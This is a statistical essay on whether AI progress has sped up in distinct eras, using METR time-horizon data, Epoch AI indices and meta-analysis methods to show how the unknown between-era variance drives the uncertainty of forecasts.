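The compute trend shows no clear break in 2024, but several measures of capability do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the length of tasks frontier models can complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were made of straight lines: a single trend, a trend with at most one bend, and separate trends for other models and for reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer. The other five accelerated smoothly.

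Epoch AI used BIC only to place the bend in the bent line. It ranked the eight curves by fitting each one to the early data, measuring how well it predicted the following six months, then adding one more observation and repeating the process. It then dropped observations to see whether the ranking held.

Separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as other models'. On the log scale, that is a gap of 0.7 to 1.1, comparable to the 1.32 for compute in 2010. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

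WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can train on the results. The speed-up may therefore be real but largely limited to such fields.

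METR's data show a similar pattern, as the doubling time shortens when the fit starts later. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and compared the two:

| Systems included | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
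| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The systems released since 2024 appear in all three rows, so the rates are not separate estimates and a forecaster can't treat the rows as three eras. A smooth acceleration would produce the same sequence. The size of the speed-up also depends on the tasks, since the ratio between the first and last rows is 1.8 with the old tasks and 2.2 with the new ones. Most of that change came from older models scoring lower and newer ones higher. The new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

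Where a forecaster places the boundary between eras also depends on the date of the analysis. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those figures, 2024 was only slightly faster than the earlier trend, and a forecaster would have placed the boundary at the start of 2025.

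In March 2026 METR corrected its model by removing a penalty that had flattened each system's success curve. This lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. The speed-up remains, because a 20% fall is about a third of one doubling and the 89-day trend implies almost eight doublings between the start of 2024 and late 2025. The correction would add only about four days to the doubling time. A chart by Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives fitted doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

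Another reanalysis supports METR's estimate of the doubling time more than its estimates of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

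The shape of the trend is harder to establish. The Bayesian refit of METR's data found that a straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off, all on the log scale, fitted equally well. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the others do. A reader added a line with a bend, which the refit had not included, and found that the bend fell in early 2024. The bent line received 64% of the weight in a combination with the straight line, but the two fitted almost equally well, and the reader called the result a lean rather than a clear win.

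In the reader's version, progress was 7.7 times as fast after the bend, compared with two to three times as fast in Epoch AI's. As log gaps, these estimates range from 0.7 to 2.0. A forecaster who adds a boundary at 2024 therefore has to choose between estimates of that break that, on this scale, differ by more than the size of the 2010 break.

### A further break in 2025?

The newest candidate is October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and published their findings in November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

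That interval implies a z of about 4, so by the formula for two eras, the likelihood at τ = 0 is 0.2% of its peak. But the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which analysis to use. METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. With the same standard error, a ratio of 1.4 has a z of about 2.1, and the likelihood at τ = 0 rises to 37% of its peak.

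Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Part of the case also rests on models Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate afterwards. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included. A step and a change of rate look alike over a short period, but only a change of rate counts as a new era in the two-level model.

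Other evidence from the same period suggests the opposite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real internal research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

METR's chart can't settle the disagreement, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

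### Shorter eras are noisier

A forecaster who accepts every proposed boundary could count four or five eras instead of two, but each would be shorter. The standard error of a fitted growth rate is proportional to 1/(T√n), where T is the length of the period and n is the number of systems in it. Cutting a record into k equal pieces divides both T and n by k, so the standard error for each piece is k√k times as large as for the whole record. It is 2.8 times as large for halves and 8 times as large for quarters.

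Epoch AI's estimates fit this rule fairly well. The period from February 2022 to May 2024 covers about a sixth of the time since 2010. If releases had been evenly spaced, the standard error of its estimate would be about 16 times that for the whole period. The ratio from the published intervals is about 12, probably because notable models appeared more often in later years.

More eras give more degrees of freedom, and noisier eras make each one worth less. For J eras with the same standard error s, the approximate standard error of the estimate of τ is

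(τ² + s²) / (τ · √(2(J − 1)))

This large-sample formula is only a rough guide for so few eras. The table applies it to a record with s = 0.05, about the value for compute since 2010, cut into equal pieces. It generously assumes that each piece has its own true rate.

| Pieces | s of each piece | Standard error of τ, if τ = 0.3 | Standard error of τ, if τ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
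| 3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Even under this assumption, the gain stops at three or four pieces, and more cuts then make τ harder to estimate. If the rate stayed constant since 2010, the pieces all share one true rate, so their agreement would lower the estimate of τ without being evidence of how much separate eras differ.

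### Choosing the boundaries from the data

Placing boundaries where the trend seems to change exaggerates the gaps between eras. Suppose progress has the same true rate in three consecutive periods, and a forecaster has an equally noisy estimate for each. The forecaster wants two eras and can put the boundary after the first period or after the second. If the boundary is fixed in advance, the squared gap averages S², where S is the gap's standard error, and the best-fitting τ is zero 68% of the time. If the forecaster picks whichever boundary gives the larger gap, the squared gap averages 1 + √3/π, or 1.55, times S². The best-fitting τ is then zero only 50% of the time, so half of such records would seem to show a difference between eras where none exists.

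Searching over many dates gives more chances to find a large gap, so it inflates the estimated gap further. Of the dates that leave at least ten systems on each side, Epoch AI's piecewise fits to the compute data use the one that minimises the BIC. This is a reasonable way to look for a break, but the gap it finds is too large to use as an ordinary estimate of d.

The bend in METR's data came from a similar search. One analyst tested how stable its date was by refitting the bent line several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the systems. Half the dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% were at the start of 2023 or before. The date is fairly stable, though the estimated size of the bend is still biased because every refit chose the date with the best fit.

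### Several measures of one era

Epoch AI's three accelerating measures cover the same transition and share many models and two subjects, so they aren't three independent observations of how much eras differ. Using several measures can reduce the error in measuring the gap between two eras, but it can't show how large the gap between two other eras would have been.

Counting each measure separately would make the estimate look much more precise than it is. If a forecaster treated one perfectly measured gap as three independent gaps because it was measured in three ways, the ratio between the ends of the 95% interval for τ would fall from about 70 to 6.6. WeirdML V2 also shows that whether there was a break at all can depend on the choice of measures.

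### Dating a break by its cause

The best reply to the selection problem is that some breaks have an outside cause. A new training method has a release date, which a forecaster can use as a boundary without looking at the trend. The 2010 boundary comes close to this, since Sevilla and colleagues chose it on historical grounds.

Epoch AI's split between reasoning models and others goes further, because it assigns each model to a trend by type instead of date. The timing still doesn't fit the explanation perfectly. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but 95% of the refits of METR's data put the bend before mid-May of that year. Several models without long chains of reasoning are already on the faster trend. Within the same few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power per answer,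 and Epoch AI doesn't claim to separate these causes.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a similar problem with October 2025. New data, more staff or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but they can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI for research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The effect of that use grows as the models improve, so it can't be tied to a single release date.

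Even when possible causes have clear dates, a forecaster can still choose which ones to count. Reasoning models count as the start of an era because progress sped up around the time they appeared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022, was also a major new method, but METR's trend doesn't bend there and nobody proposes that it started an era.

If new methods define the eras, a fair count has to include methods that had no visible effect, because leaving them out raises τ. Suppose that the log growth rate was constant before 2024 and then rose by 0.9. With two perfectly measured eras, the best-fitting τ is 0.64. If the forecaster also starts an era in 2022, the log rates relative to the pre-2024 rate are 0, 0 and 0.9, and τ falls to 0.52. Adding another era for a method with no visible effect lowers τ to 0.45.

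### Do successive eras behave like separate draws?

The two-level model requires exchangeable eras as well as fair boundaries. If the eras were exchangeable, the next one would have a 1/(J + 1) chance of being faster than all J earlier ones, or one in four after three eras.

Few people who accept the recent breaks would give such low odds. If reasoning models made progress 2.5 times as fast, and it then sped up by a further factor of 1.9, the three capability eras have relative rates of 1, 2.5 and 4.75. Three exchangeable eras would be in rising order by chance one time in six, so the order alone is weak evidence against exchangeability. The explanation for the speed-up is stronger evidence, because if AI systems built in one era help to produce the next, the rates depend on one another and we have reason to expect them to rise.

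Compute is a partial counterexample, because growth in frontier compute slowed after 2018. Growth in an input that depends on money and hardware may speed up in some eras and slow down in others, while research done by AI pushes capabilities in one direction. A forecaster could therefore treat eras as exchangeable for compute but not for capabilities.

Neighbouring eras may also resemble each other because they share researchers, hardware and methods. This makes the eras in the record look more alike than eras in general. If the true rates of adjacent eras had a correlation of 0.5, and those two steps apart 0.25, the variance among three eras would average 58% of τ². This bias is in the opposite direction to the one from selecting boundaries, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

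Epoch AI raises the possibility that compute growth has been accelerating smoothly over the long run, in which case there would be no eras to count. If the log growth rate rose steadily by a total of R over the whole record, cutting the record into two equal slices would give a τ of 0.35R, and cutting it into ten would give 0.30R. But the upper end of the 95% interval for τ would fall from about 70 times the lower end to 2.7 times. The forecaster would become much more confident in τ, yet every forecast would still be too low, because the next slice would lie about two standard deviations above the average of the past slices however finely the record was cut.

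## Which forecasts depend on the between-era variance?

How much the uncertainty about τ matters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The average rate over all possible eras depends on τ more than the present era's rate does and less than the next era's. An interval for that average is easy to mistake for a forecast of the next era's rate. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) reports that people have sometimes misinterpreted the results of the same model in medicine, and that statisticians proposed a separate prediction interval for applying those results to new groups of patients.

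### From the average to the next era

Suppose a forecaster knows τ and uses the plain average of the J era estimates, with equal weights, to predict a new era. Three independent errors separate that average from the new era's true rate:

- The new era differs from the population average μ by a draw with variance τ².
- The average of the J true rates differs from μ with variance τ²/J, because only J eras have happened.
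- The average of the estimates differs from the average of the true rates with variance Σs_j²/J², because of measurement error.

The variances add, so the prediction for a new era has variance

V = τ²(1 + 1/J) + Σs_j²/J²

The interval for μ leaves out the first error, so the variance used to compute it is τ²/J + Σs_j²/J². Röver gives the general version, in which each era's weight is 1/(s_j² + τ²). For the three compute eras, the centre is 11.0 months with those weights when τ is 0.3, compared with 10.6 months with equal weights, and the difference shrinks as τ grows.

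The table gives 95% ranges for the doubling time, in months unless another unit is shown. The present era is the large-scale trend, and its estimate is pooled with those of the other two eras.

| τ | Present era | Average over all eras | Next era |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.2 to 15 | 7.2 to 16 | 5.2 to 22 |
| 0.64 | 6.8 to 15 | 5.0 to 23 | 2.5 to 46 |
| 2 | 6.7 to 15 | 1.1 to 103 | 3.5 days to 82 years |

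All three values of τ are compatible with the data, but the forecast for the next era is informative or useless depending on which one we use.

Better measurement of past eras would hardly help, because measurement error accounts for about 2% of V at τ = 0.64. More eras would help mainly by narrowing the range of plausible values for τ, since even an unlimited number would reduce the standard deviation for a new era only from 1.15τ to τ.

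The centre of the forecast is also open to dispute, because equal weighting gives the 1952 to 2010 era as much influence as either later trend. Without that era, the centre would be 7.5 months instead of 10.6.

### Why the spread of past eras is easier to estimate

The finite-population standard deviation (F) covers only the eras that happened, so a forecaster can estimate it more precisely than τ. Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005) explains why with an example of two accurately measured groups, which still provide only one noisy measurement of τ².

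For any number of eras measured without error, the relationship between the two is

F² = τ² · χ²/(J − 1)

where χ² is an unobserved draw from a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. More data on each era reduce the uncertainty about F, but they reveal nothing about the draw. For the three compute eras, F is about 0.66, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, while the interval for τ runs from about 0.3 to 4.2.

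In *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, one statistician doubted that F is often worth estimating. Analysts who care about specific groups usually want to rank them or measure the differences between them, while those who want a general law treat the groups as part of a larger hypothetical population, even when no other groups exist, as with the 50 US states. The same objection applies to AI eras. Someone who asks how much deep learning changed the growth of compute wants the gap between two eras, and someone who asks about the next era needs τ, so F is not the direct answer to either question.

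In his *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"*, Gelman explained that he emphasised finite-population summaries for continuity with the classical method. He added that a positive superpopulation variance is inherently hard to estimate even with five groups, and that the classical analysis partly avoids this difficulty by testing whether the variance is zero. For compute, such a test would not help the forecaster choose between 0.3 and 2.

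### The next era when τ is unknown

The ranges in the first table assume that the forecaster knows τ. Using the F of past eras instead makes the forecast too confident. If past eras are measured perfectly and F replaces τ in the formula for V, the nominal 95% range contains the next era's rate 81% of the time with three past eras and 70% of the time with two.

Replacing 1.96 with a quantile of the t distribution, as in the wider interval for the average, corrects this exactly if measurement error is negligible and the model holds. For three eras the multiplier is 4.3, which widens the range for the next compute doubling time to between 12 days and 24 years. With only the first two eras, the range is about 15 seconds to 1.8 million years.

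Results from medicine are similar. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* found that, in realistic settings, an established prediction interval could contain the new effect far less often than it should. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) tested intervals that allow for uncertainty in τ. In its simulations, the 95% intervals typically reached 95% coverage with more than three studies, while versions that ignored the uncertainty typically did not. AI forecasters have at most about three eras, just too few for these intervals to be reliable.

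The Bayesian alternative is the posterior predictive distribution, and *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2019) takes its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the prediction interval. For the three compute eras, four hyperpriors give these ranges for the next era's doubling time, with equal weights for the average:

| Hyperprior on τ | Middle 50% | Middle 95% |
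|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 6.9 to 16 months | 2.2 to 50 months |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 6.0 to 19 months | 1.1 months to 8.5 years |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 5.9 to 19 months | 3 weeks to 13 years |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 25 | 4.0 to 28 months | 80 minutes to 5,000 years |

The first three hyperpriors give nearly the same range for the middle half of the distribution. Even the half-Cauchy with scale 25, which is close to a uniform prior here, only widens that range from roughly threefold to sevenfold. The 95% ranges differ far more, because they depend on large values of τ that data from three eras cannot rule out.

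### Infinite variances and infinite means

Some summaries of the next era's rate don't exist under common hyperpriors. For large τ, the half-Cauchy density falls as 1/τ² and the likelihood falls as 1/τ^(J − 1), so the posterior density falls as 1/τ^(J + 1). The posterior probability that τ exceeds a large value t therefore falls as 1/t^J.

The next era's log rate is μ plus τ times a standard normal draw, so its tails shrink at the same speed. That is how a t distribution with J degrees of freedom behaves, and its variance is infinite when J is 2. The same calculation for other hyperpriors gives:

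| Hyperprior on τ | Degrees of freedom of the matching t distribution | Variance with two eras | Variance with three eras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | J − 2 | no posterior | infinite, and no mean |
| Inverse-gamma(ε, ε) on τ², small ε | just over J − 1 | infinite | barely finite |
| Half-Cauchy, any scale | J | infinite | finite |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom | J + 3 | finite | finite |
| Exponential or half-normal | thinner tails than any t | finite | finite |

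The scale of the half-Cauchy does not affect this result. With two eras, a scale of 0.1 and a scale of 25 both give an infinite variance.

*Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007), a paper on the economics of climate change, shows that when an uncertain parameter scales the size of shocks, the predictive distribution has fatter tails, even after Bayesian learning about that parameter. In a model of eras, that parameter is τ.

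Forecasts of ordinary rates are even more sensitive to τ than forecasts of log rates. For a fixed τ, the expected rate is the median rate times exp(V/2), where V is the variance of the forecast log rate. For the three compute eras, this factor is 1.07 at τ = 0.3, 1.3 at τ = 0.64, 14 at τ = 2 and about 43,000 at τ = 4, which is still inside the 95% interval for τ. The average over τ is finite only if the posterior falls faster than exp(V/2) grows. Since V contains τ²(1 + 1/J), the hyperprior needs a tail at least as thin as a normal distribution's. Half-Cauchy, half-t, exponential and inverse-gamma priors all have thicker tails, so they make the expected rate infinite.

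A half-normal prior with scale A falls as exp(−τ²/(2A²)), so the expected rate is finite when

A² < J/(J + 1)

and infinite when A² is larger. The limit for A is about 0.82 with two eras and 0.87 with three, and it never passes 1, however many eras there are. Of the two half-normal scales that Friede and colleagues used in their simulations, 0.5 gives a finite expected rate and 1 does not. The unit half-normal that Gelman now favours therefore gives an infinite expected growth rate for the next era. It also gives an infinite expected doubling time, because the distribution of log rates has the same kind of tail on both sides.

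The problem is well known for log-normal data, meaning data whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. Fabrizi and Trivisano (2012), in *Bayesian Estimation of Log-Normal Means with Finite Quadratic Expected Loss*, point out that many popular priors for the variance of the logs leave the posterior without finite moments. They propose a different family of priors, with parameters constrained to keep the moments finite.

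As with the uniform prior on log τ, simulation software prints a finite expected rate with no warning message, but that figure depends on the most extreme draws and doesn't converge as the number of draws increases.

Unlike means, medians and other quantiles are always finite when the posterior is proper. They also give the same answer whether the forecaster works with growth rates or doubling times, whereas even finite means depend on that choice. Under the half-normal prior with scale 0.5, the mean doubling time for the next compute era is about 14.6 months, but the mean growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of 7.7 months. The median is 10.6 months either way.

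Quantiles leave out the extreme outcomes that matter most to anyone planning for a catastrophe, and an expected loss depends on those outcomes. But with two or three eras, the hyperprior almost entirely determines the far tail, so an infinite expected rate isn't evidence that an extremely fast era is likely. Someone who needs an expected loss has to set a limit on how fast progress could be and justify it on other grounds.

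Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on τ, but a large τ can raise them only so far, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If a new era has a median hazard of 1/300 a year, the chance that it produces AGI within ten years is 3.3% at τ = 0, 5.1% at τ = 1, 12% at τ = 2 and about 29% at τ = 5. This chance stays below one half however large τ becomes, even when the expected hazard is infinite.

### If the present era continues

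Many forecasters condition their forecasts on present trends continuing. Such forecasts barely depend on τ, as the table of compute ranges shows, but anyone who acts on one also needs to know how likely those trends are to continue.

The chance of another boundary is hard to estimate from the compute record, which has only two, in 2010 and late 2015. If boundaries arrive at a constant average rate, two in the 70 years from 1952 to 2022 imply a 13% chance of another within five years, while two in the 12 years from 2010 imply 57%. Even if the rate is constant, 57% is too high because the 12-year count begins at a boundary. But the 13% estimate relies on the assumption that the 1950s are as good a guide as recent years to how long eras last today.

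When the present era ends, the next era's rate still has a 39% chance of falling inside the present era's 95% range if τ = 0.64. The table gives the chance that the rate five years ahead lies inside that range, counting both the case where the present era continues and the case where it ends.

| Chance that the era ends within five years | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.64 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 91% | 88% | 84% |
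| 57% | 79% | 64% | 49% |

A forecaster's 95% range could therefore be right only half the time. The objection is much stronger over short periods. With τ at 0.64, a 95% range for a forecast one year ahead has a 93% chance of being right if boundaries arrive at the slower rate and an 86% chance if they arrive at the faster one.

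## What can a forecaster do about it?

A forecast that crosses a change of era needs a value or a distribution for τ, and two or three eras are too few to estimate one. Of the remedies, only borrowing τ from other fields adds evidence. The others help a forecaster choose a reasonable assumption, show how much the forecast depends on it, or limit the damage if it is wrong.

### Choosing a scale from ratios between eras

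Few people have an opinion on whether τ is 0.5 or 1, but many could say whether it would surprise them if one era grew ten times as fast as another. Under the two-level model, half of all pairs of eras have growth rates that differ by less than a factor of exp(0.95τ), and 95% differ by less than exp(2.77τ). The 95% limit is a factor of 4 if τ is 0.5 and a factor of 16 if τ is 1.

A forecaster who thinks that only one pair of eras in twenty would differ more than tenfold can calculate τ = ln(10)/2.77 = 0.83. The forecaster then has to decide how that number sets the hyperprior. If τ has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.83, the half-normal prior has a scale of 0.42. If 5% of pairs should differ more than tenfold after averaging over the whole hyperprior, the scale is 0.75. Röver and colleagues cite two medical analyses that made this choice differently. Both started from a range of half to double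 the average effect, but one got a scale of 0.18 and the other 0.32.

Hard limits on the quantity can also help. Röver and colleagues point out that if a measure has a lowest and a highest possible value, groups spread evenly between them have a standard deviation equal to the range divided by 3.46. Suppose a forecaster is sure that no era's compute could double more than once a month or less than once in ten years. The range in natural logs is then 4.8, and eras spread evenly across it would have a τ of 1.4. This rough argument rules out most of the interval for τ from the first two compute eras, which runs from 0.38 to 30.

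Another reference point is the standard deviation of a single observation, since groups usually differ by much less than the individuals inside them. Röver and colleagues estimate it by multiplying a group's standard error by the square root of its sample size. For the compute eras, this gives 0.6 before 2010 and 1.6 afterwards, or 0.4 with the second regression for the deep-learning era. These estimates vary too much to be useful, partly because the precision of a growth rate depends on the length of the era as well as the number of systems.

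Röver and colleagues work through seven meta-analyses of two to five studies. For four of them they choose a half-normal prior with scale 0.5. They use a scale of 1 for remission rates among patients on placebo, because those trials were not designed to measure that rate and it probably varies more. In the two trials of immunosuppressive drugs for children with liver transplants, the data are compatible with values of τ up to 10 or 20. With a scale of 0.5, the combined interval for the odds ratio is roughly 0.05 to 0.5, compared with 0 to 129 under the method based on the t distribution. But the posterior for τ is almost identical to the prior, so the narrower interval comes from the prior. The data had more influence in four trials of music therapy for depression, where one effect was about three times as large as the others and the interval for τ excluded zero.

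A forecaster shouldn't copy this medical scale of 0.5 without a reason. In a classification for log odds ratios that Röver and colleagues quote, τ above 0.5 is "fairly high" and τ above 1 is "fairly extreme". The best-fitting τ for the first two compute eras is 0.92, and the prior with scale 0.5 gives only a 7% chance that τ is higher than that.

A forecaster who chooses the scale by judgement may also count the same evidence twice. Most people's sense of how much AI eras can differ comes from the two or three eras in the compute record, and the forecaster then updates on that record.

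### Borrowing τ from other fields

Medical researchers can look up how much trials usually differ. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, analysed 6,492 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, containing about 29,000 studies. They fitted the two-level model to each one and added a third level, where τ² varies between meta-analyses. The third level gives a predictive distribution for τ² in a future meta-analysis, which a researcher with only two or three trials can use as a hyperprior.

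Even with this much evidence, the general distribution is wide. Its median τ is about 0.18, in units of the standard deviation among patients, and its 95% range runs from about 0.014 to 2.3. Rhodes and colleagues also found large differences between medical areas. In respiratory medicine τ² was about an eighth of its value in cardiovascular medicine, while in cancer it was ten times the cardiovascular value, though only 24 meta-analyses concerned cancer. A researcher who borrowed τ from the wrong area could be far off.

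*Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (Röver, Sturtz and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler version of the procedure. The analyst assembles a set of past meta-analyses under stated inclusion rules and assumes that their values of τ come from a half-normal distribution with an unknown scale. Fitting all the meta-analyses together gives a distribution for that scale, and hence for the next τ. The analyst should not just collect published estimates of τ, because so many of them are zero. For 40 meta-analyses from a German health institute, covering 131 studies in total, the average scale was 0.22, less than half the usual 0.5.

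A similar collection for AI would contain histories of technologies such as computer chips, batteries or DNA sequencing, each divided into eras with a measured growth rate and a standard error. No such collection appears to exist, but even a small one might help a lot. If ten technologies had three well-measured eras each and all shared the same τ, they would provide 20 degrees of freedom instead of 2. The upper end of the 95% interval for τ would be about 1.9 times the lower end, instead of 12 times.

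The medical results make a shared τ hard to believe, and the choice of histories would largely determine the estimate. Hanson's three modes of world economic growth imply a τ of about 4.6, while the three compute eras give 0.64. Historians also tend to write about technologies that had dramatic breaks and to put era boundaries at those breaks, so a collection of published histories would exaggerate τ.

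A representative collection could still give the wrong τ for the next era. Weber, Hemmings and Koch (2018), in *How to use prior knowledge and still give new data a chance?*, describe the same problem in drug testing. Three trials of a kidney-transplant drug in adults had similar results, so a hyperprior learned from them would allow almost no variation. But regulators wanted to know whether children respond differently from adults, and differences among adult trials are weak evidence about that. A τ learned from technologies that people developed might likewise be too small for an era in which AI systems do much of the research.

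### Reporting forecasts at several values of τ

A forecaster can also avoid choosing a hyperprior by fixing τ at a few stated values and giving the forecast for each. For the three compute eras, the result could look like this:

| τ | Half of all pairs of eras differ by less than | 95% of pairs differ by less than | Likelihood, relative to its peak | Next era's doubling time, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
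| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.3 times | 0.23 | 5.2 to 22 months |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 0.99 | 2.7 to 42 months |
| 1 | 2.6 times | 16 times | 0.76 | 1.1 months to 8.6 years |
| 2 | 6.7 times | 256 times | 0.27 | 3.5 days to 82 years |

Readers can then choose the row that matches their own view of how much eras differ. They can also see that several rows fit the data reasonably well, which a single interval would not show.

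Gelman also recommends fixing group-level variances, but because large hierarchical models are slow to fit. In a January 2026 note on his blog, *Pinning the group-level variance parameters to speed computation for hierarchical models*, he writes that he often sets them to a value based on knowledge of the subject. He says the inferences are often not very sensitive to the choice, as long as the value is neither so small that the group estimates all shrink to zero nor so large that they become very noisy. That is true of the estimate for the present compute era, which hardly changes with τ, but the forecast for the next era depends on τ much more.

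Gelman also suggests drawing ten sets of variances from a prior, fitting the model quickly with each, and averaging the results by stacking, a method that weights models by how well they predict held-out data. He calls this a research idea and says he has never tried it. With three eras, stacking would have to learn the weights from only three held-out eras.

Averaging the rows of the table would bring back a hyperprior, because each value of τ would need a weight. If the four values start with equal weight, the likelihoods change the weights to 10%, 44%, 34% and 12%. The averaged chance that the next era's doubling time is under two months is then about 6%. Half of that comes from τ = 2, which has only 12% of the weight, so leaving that row out would roughly halve the chance.

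Röver and colleagues warn against routinely running many analyses, because the alternative results can create ambiguity and contradictory conclusions. They prefer a single prior that expresses the uncertainty about τ, chosen before the analysis. In a published forecast, a forecaster could name one hyperprior as the main assumption and add a table showing the forecast under fixed values of τ, chosen before seeing the results.

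### Estimating each era separately

A forecaster can reasonably leave τ out when describing the past and present, because estimating the deep-learning era's doubling time separately gives almost the same result as pooling.

Separate estimates also make disagreements easier to see. Weber and colleagues describe two trials, Bond and Opera, that compared omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, with a placebo for indigestion. The same company ran both trials, with nearly identical protocols and about 200 patients in each group. In Bond, 42.5% of patients on the drug had complete relief, compared with 26.0% on placebo. In Opera, the figures were 33.7% and 30.5%. Weber and colleagues think this contrast makes any combined estimate questionable, and note that drug regulators assess each piece of evidence separately before combining it.

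Using only an era's own data works least well when the era is new. For the short period from February 2022 to May 2024, pooling with the two earlier compute eras would reduce the standard error by 18% if τ were 0.64, but by 56% if τ were 0.2. A forecaster who doesn't pool therefore loses a lot of precision only if eras are quite similar.

Separate estimates provide no information about the next era, however. A forecaster who drops τ but still gives a range for the next era has to base it on something else and should say what.

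### Giving the next era a chance to be different

Statisticians who design drug trials face a similar problem when they use old data to support a new trial that may differ from the old ones. In 2014, Schmidli and colleagues proposed a robust mixture prior for the new trial. It combines an informative component, which is the prediction from past trials, with a vague component that makes little use of them. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) interprets the weight on the informative component as the prior probability that the new and old effects are related.

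For AI eras, a forecaster might give 80% weight to the prediction from the three compute eras with τ = 0.64 and 20% to a much wider one, such as the prediction with τ = 2. Before the new era begins, this only makes extreme outcomes more likely. The chance of a doubling time under two months rises from 1.3% to 5.7%, and over four fifths of that 5.7% comes from the wider prediction, whose weight the forecaster chose.

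Once the new era has produced some data, Bayes's theorem updates the weights:

new odds = old odds × (probability density of the data under the informative component / density under the vague component)

If the new data are far from the old prediction, the vague component predicts them better and gains weight. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that under severe conflict the vague component's weight approaches 1, so the old data have almost no influence.

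This protection can fail if the vague component is too wide. The table shows the updated weight on the informative component, assuming that the new era's first two years give a doubling time with a log standard error of 0.55. Both components are centred on 10.6 months.

| Doubling time in the new era | Vague standard deviation 2.3, starting weight 80% | Vague standard deviation 100, starting weight 80% | Vague standard deviation 100, starting weight 9% |
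|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 months | 91% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 3 months | 82% | 99% | 80% |
| 1 month | 39% | 94% | 28% |
| 1 week | 0.7% | 8% | 0.2% |

With a standard deviation of 100, the vague component spreads its probability over so many absurd growth rates that it gives very little to any realistic one. If compute then doubled every month in a new era, this would seem to confirm that the new era resembles the old ones, even though the old prediction gave such a doubling time less than a 1% chance. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox.

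In *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025), Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues showed this with a hypothetical trial of 150 treated and 50 control patients, and earlier data equivalent to another 100 control patients. When the vague component was almost flat, the earlier data kept all of the weight however strongly the new results contradicted them. Ratta and colleagues argue that the weight and the width have to be chosen together, and show that many pairs give practically identical results over part of the range. In the last column of the table, for example, cutting the starting weight from 80% to 9% makes up for most of the extra width.

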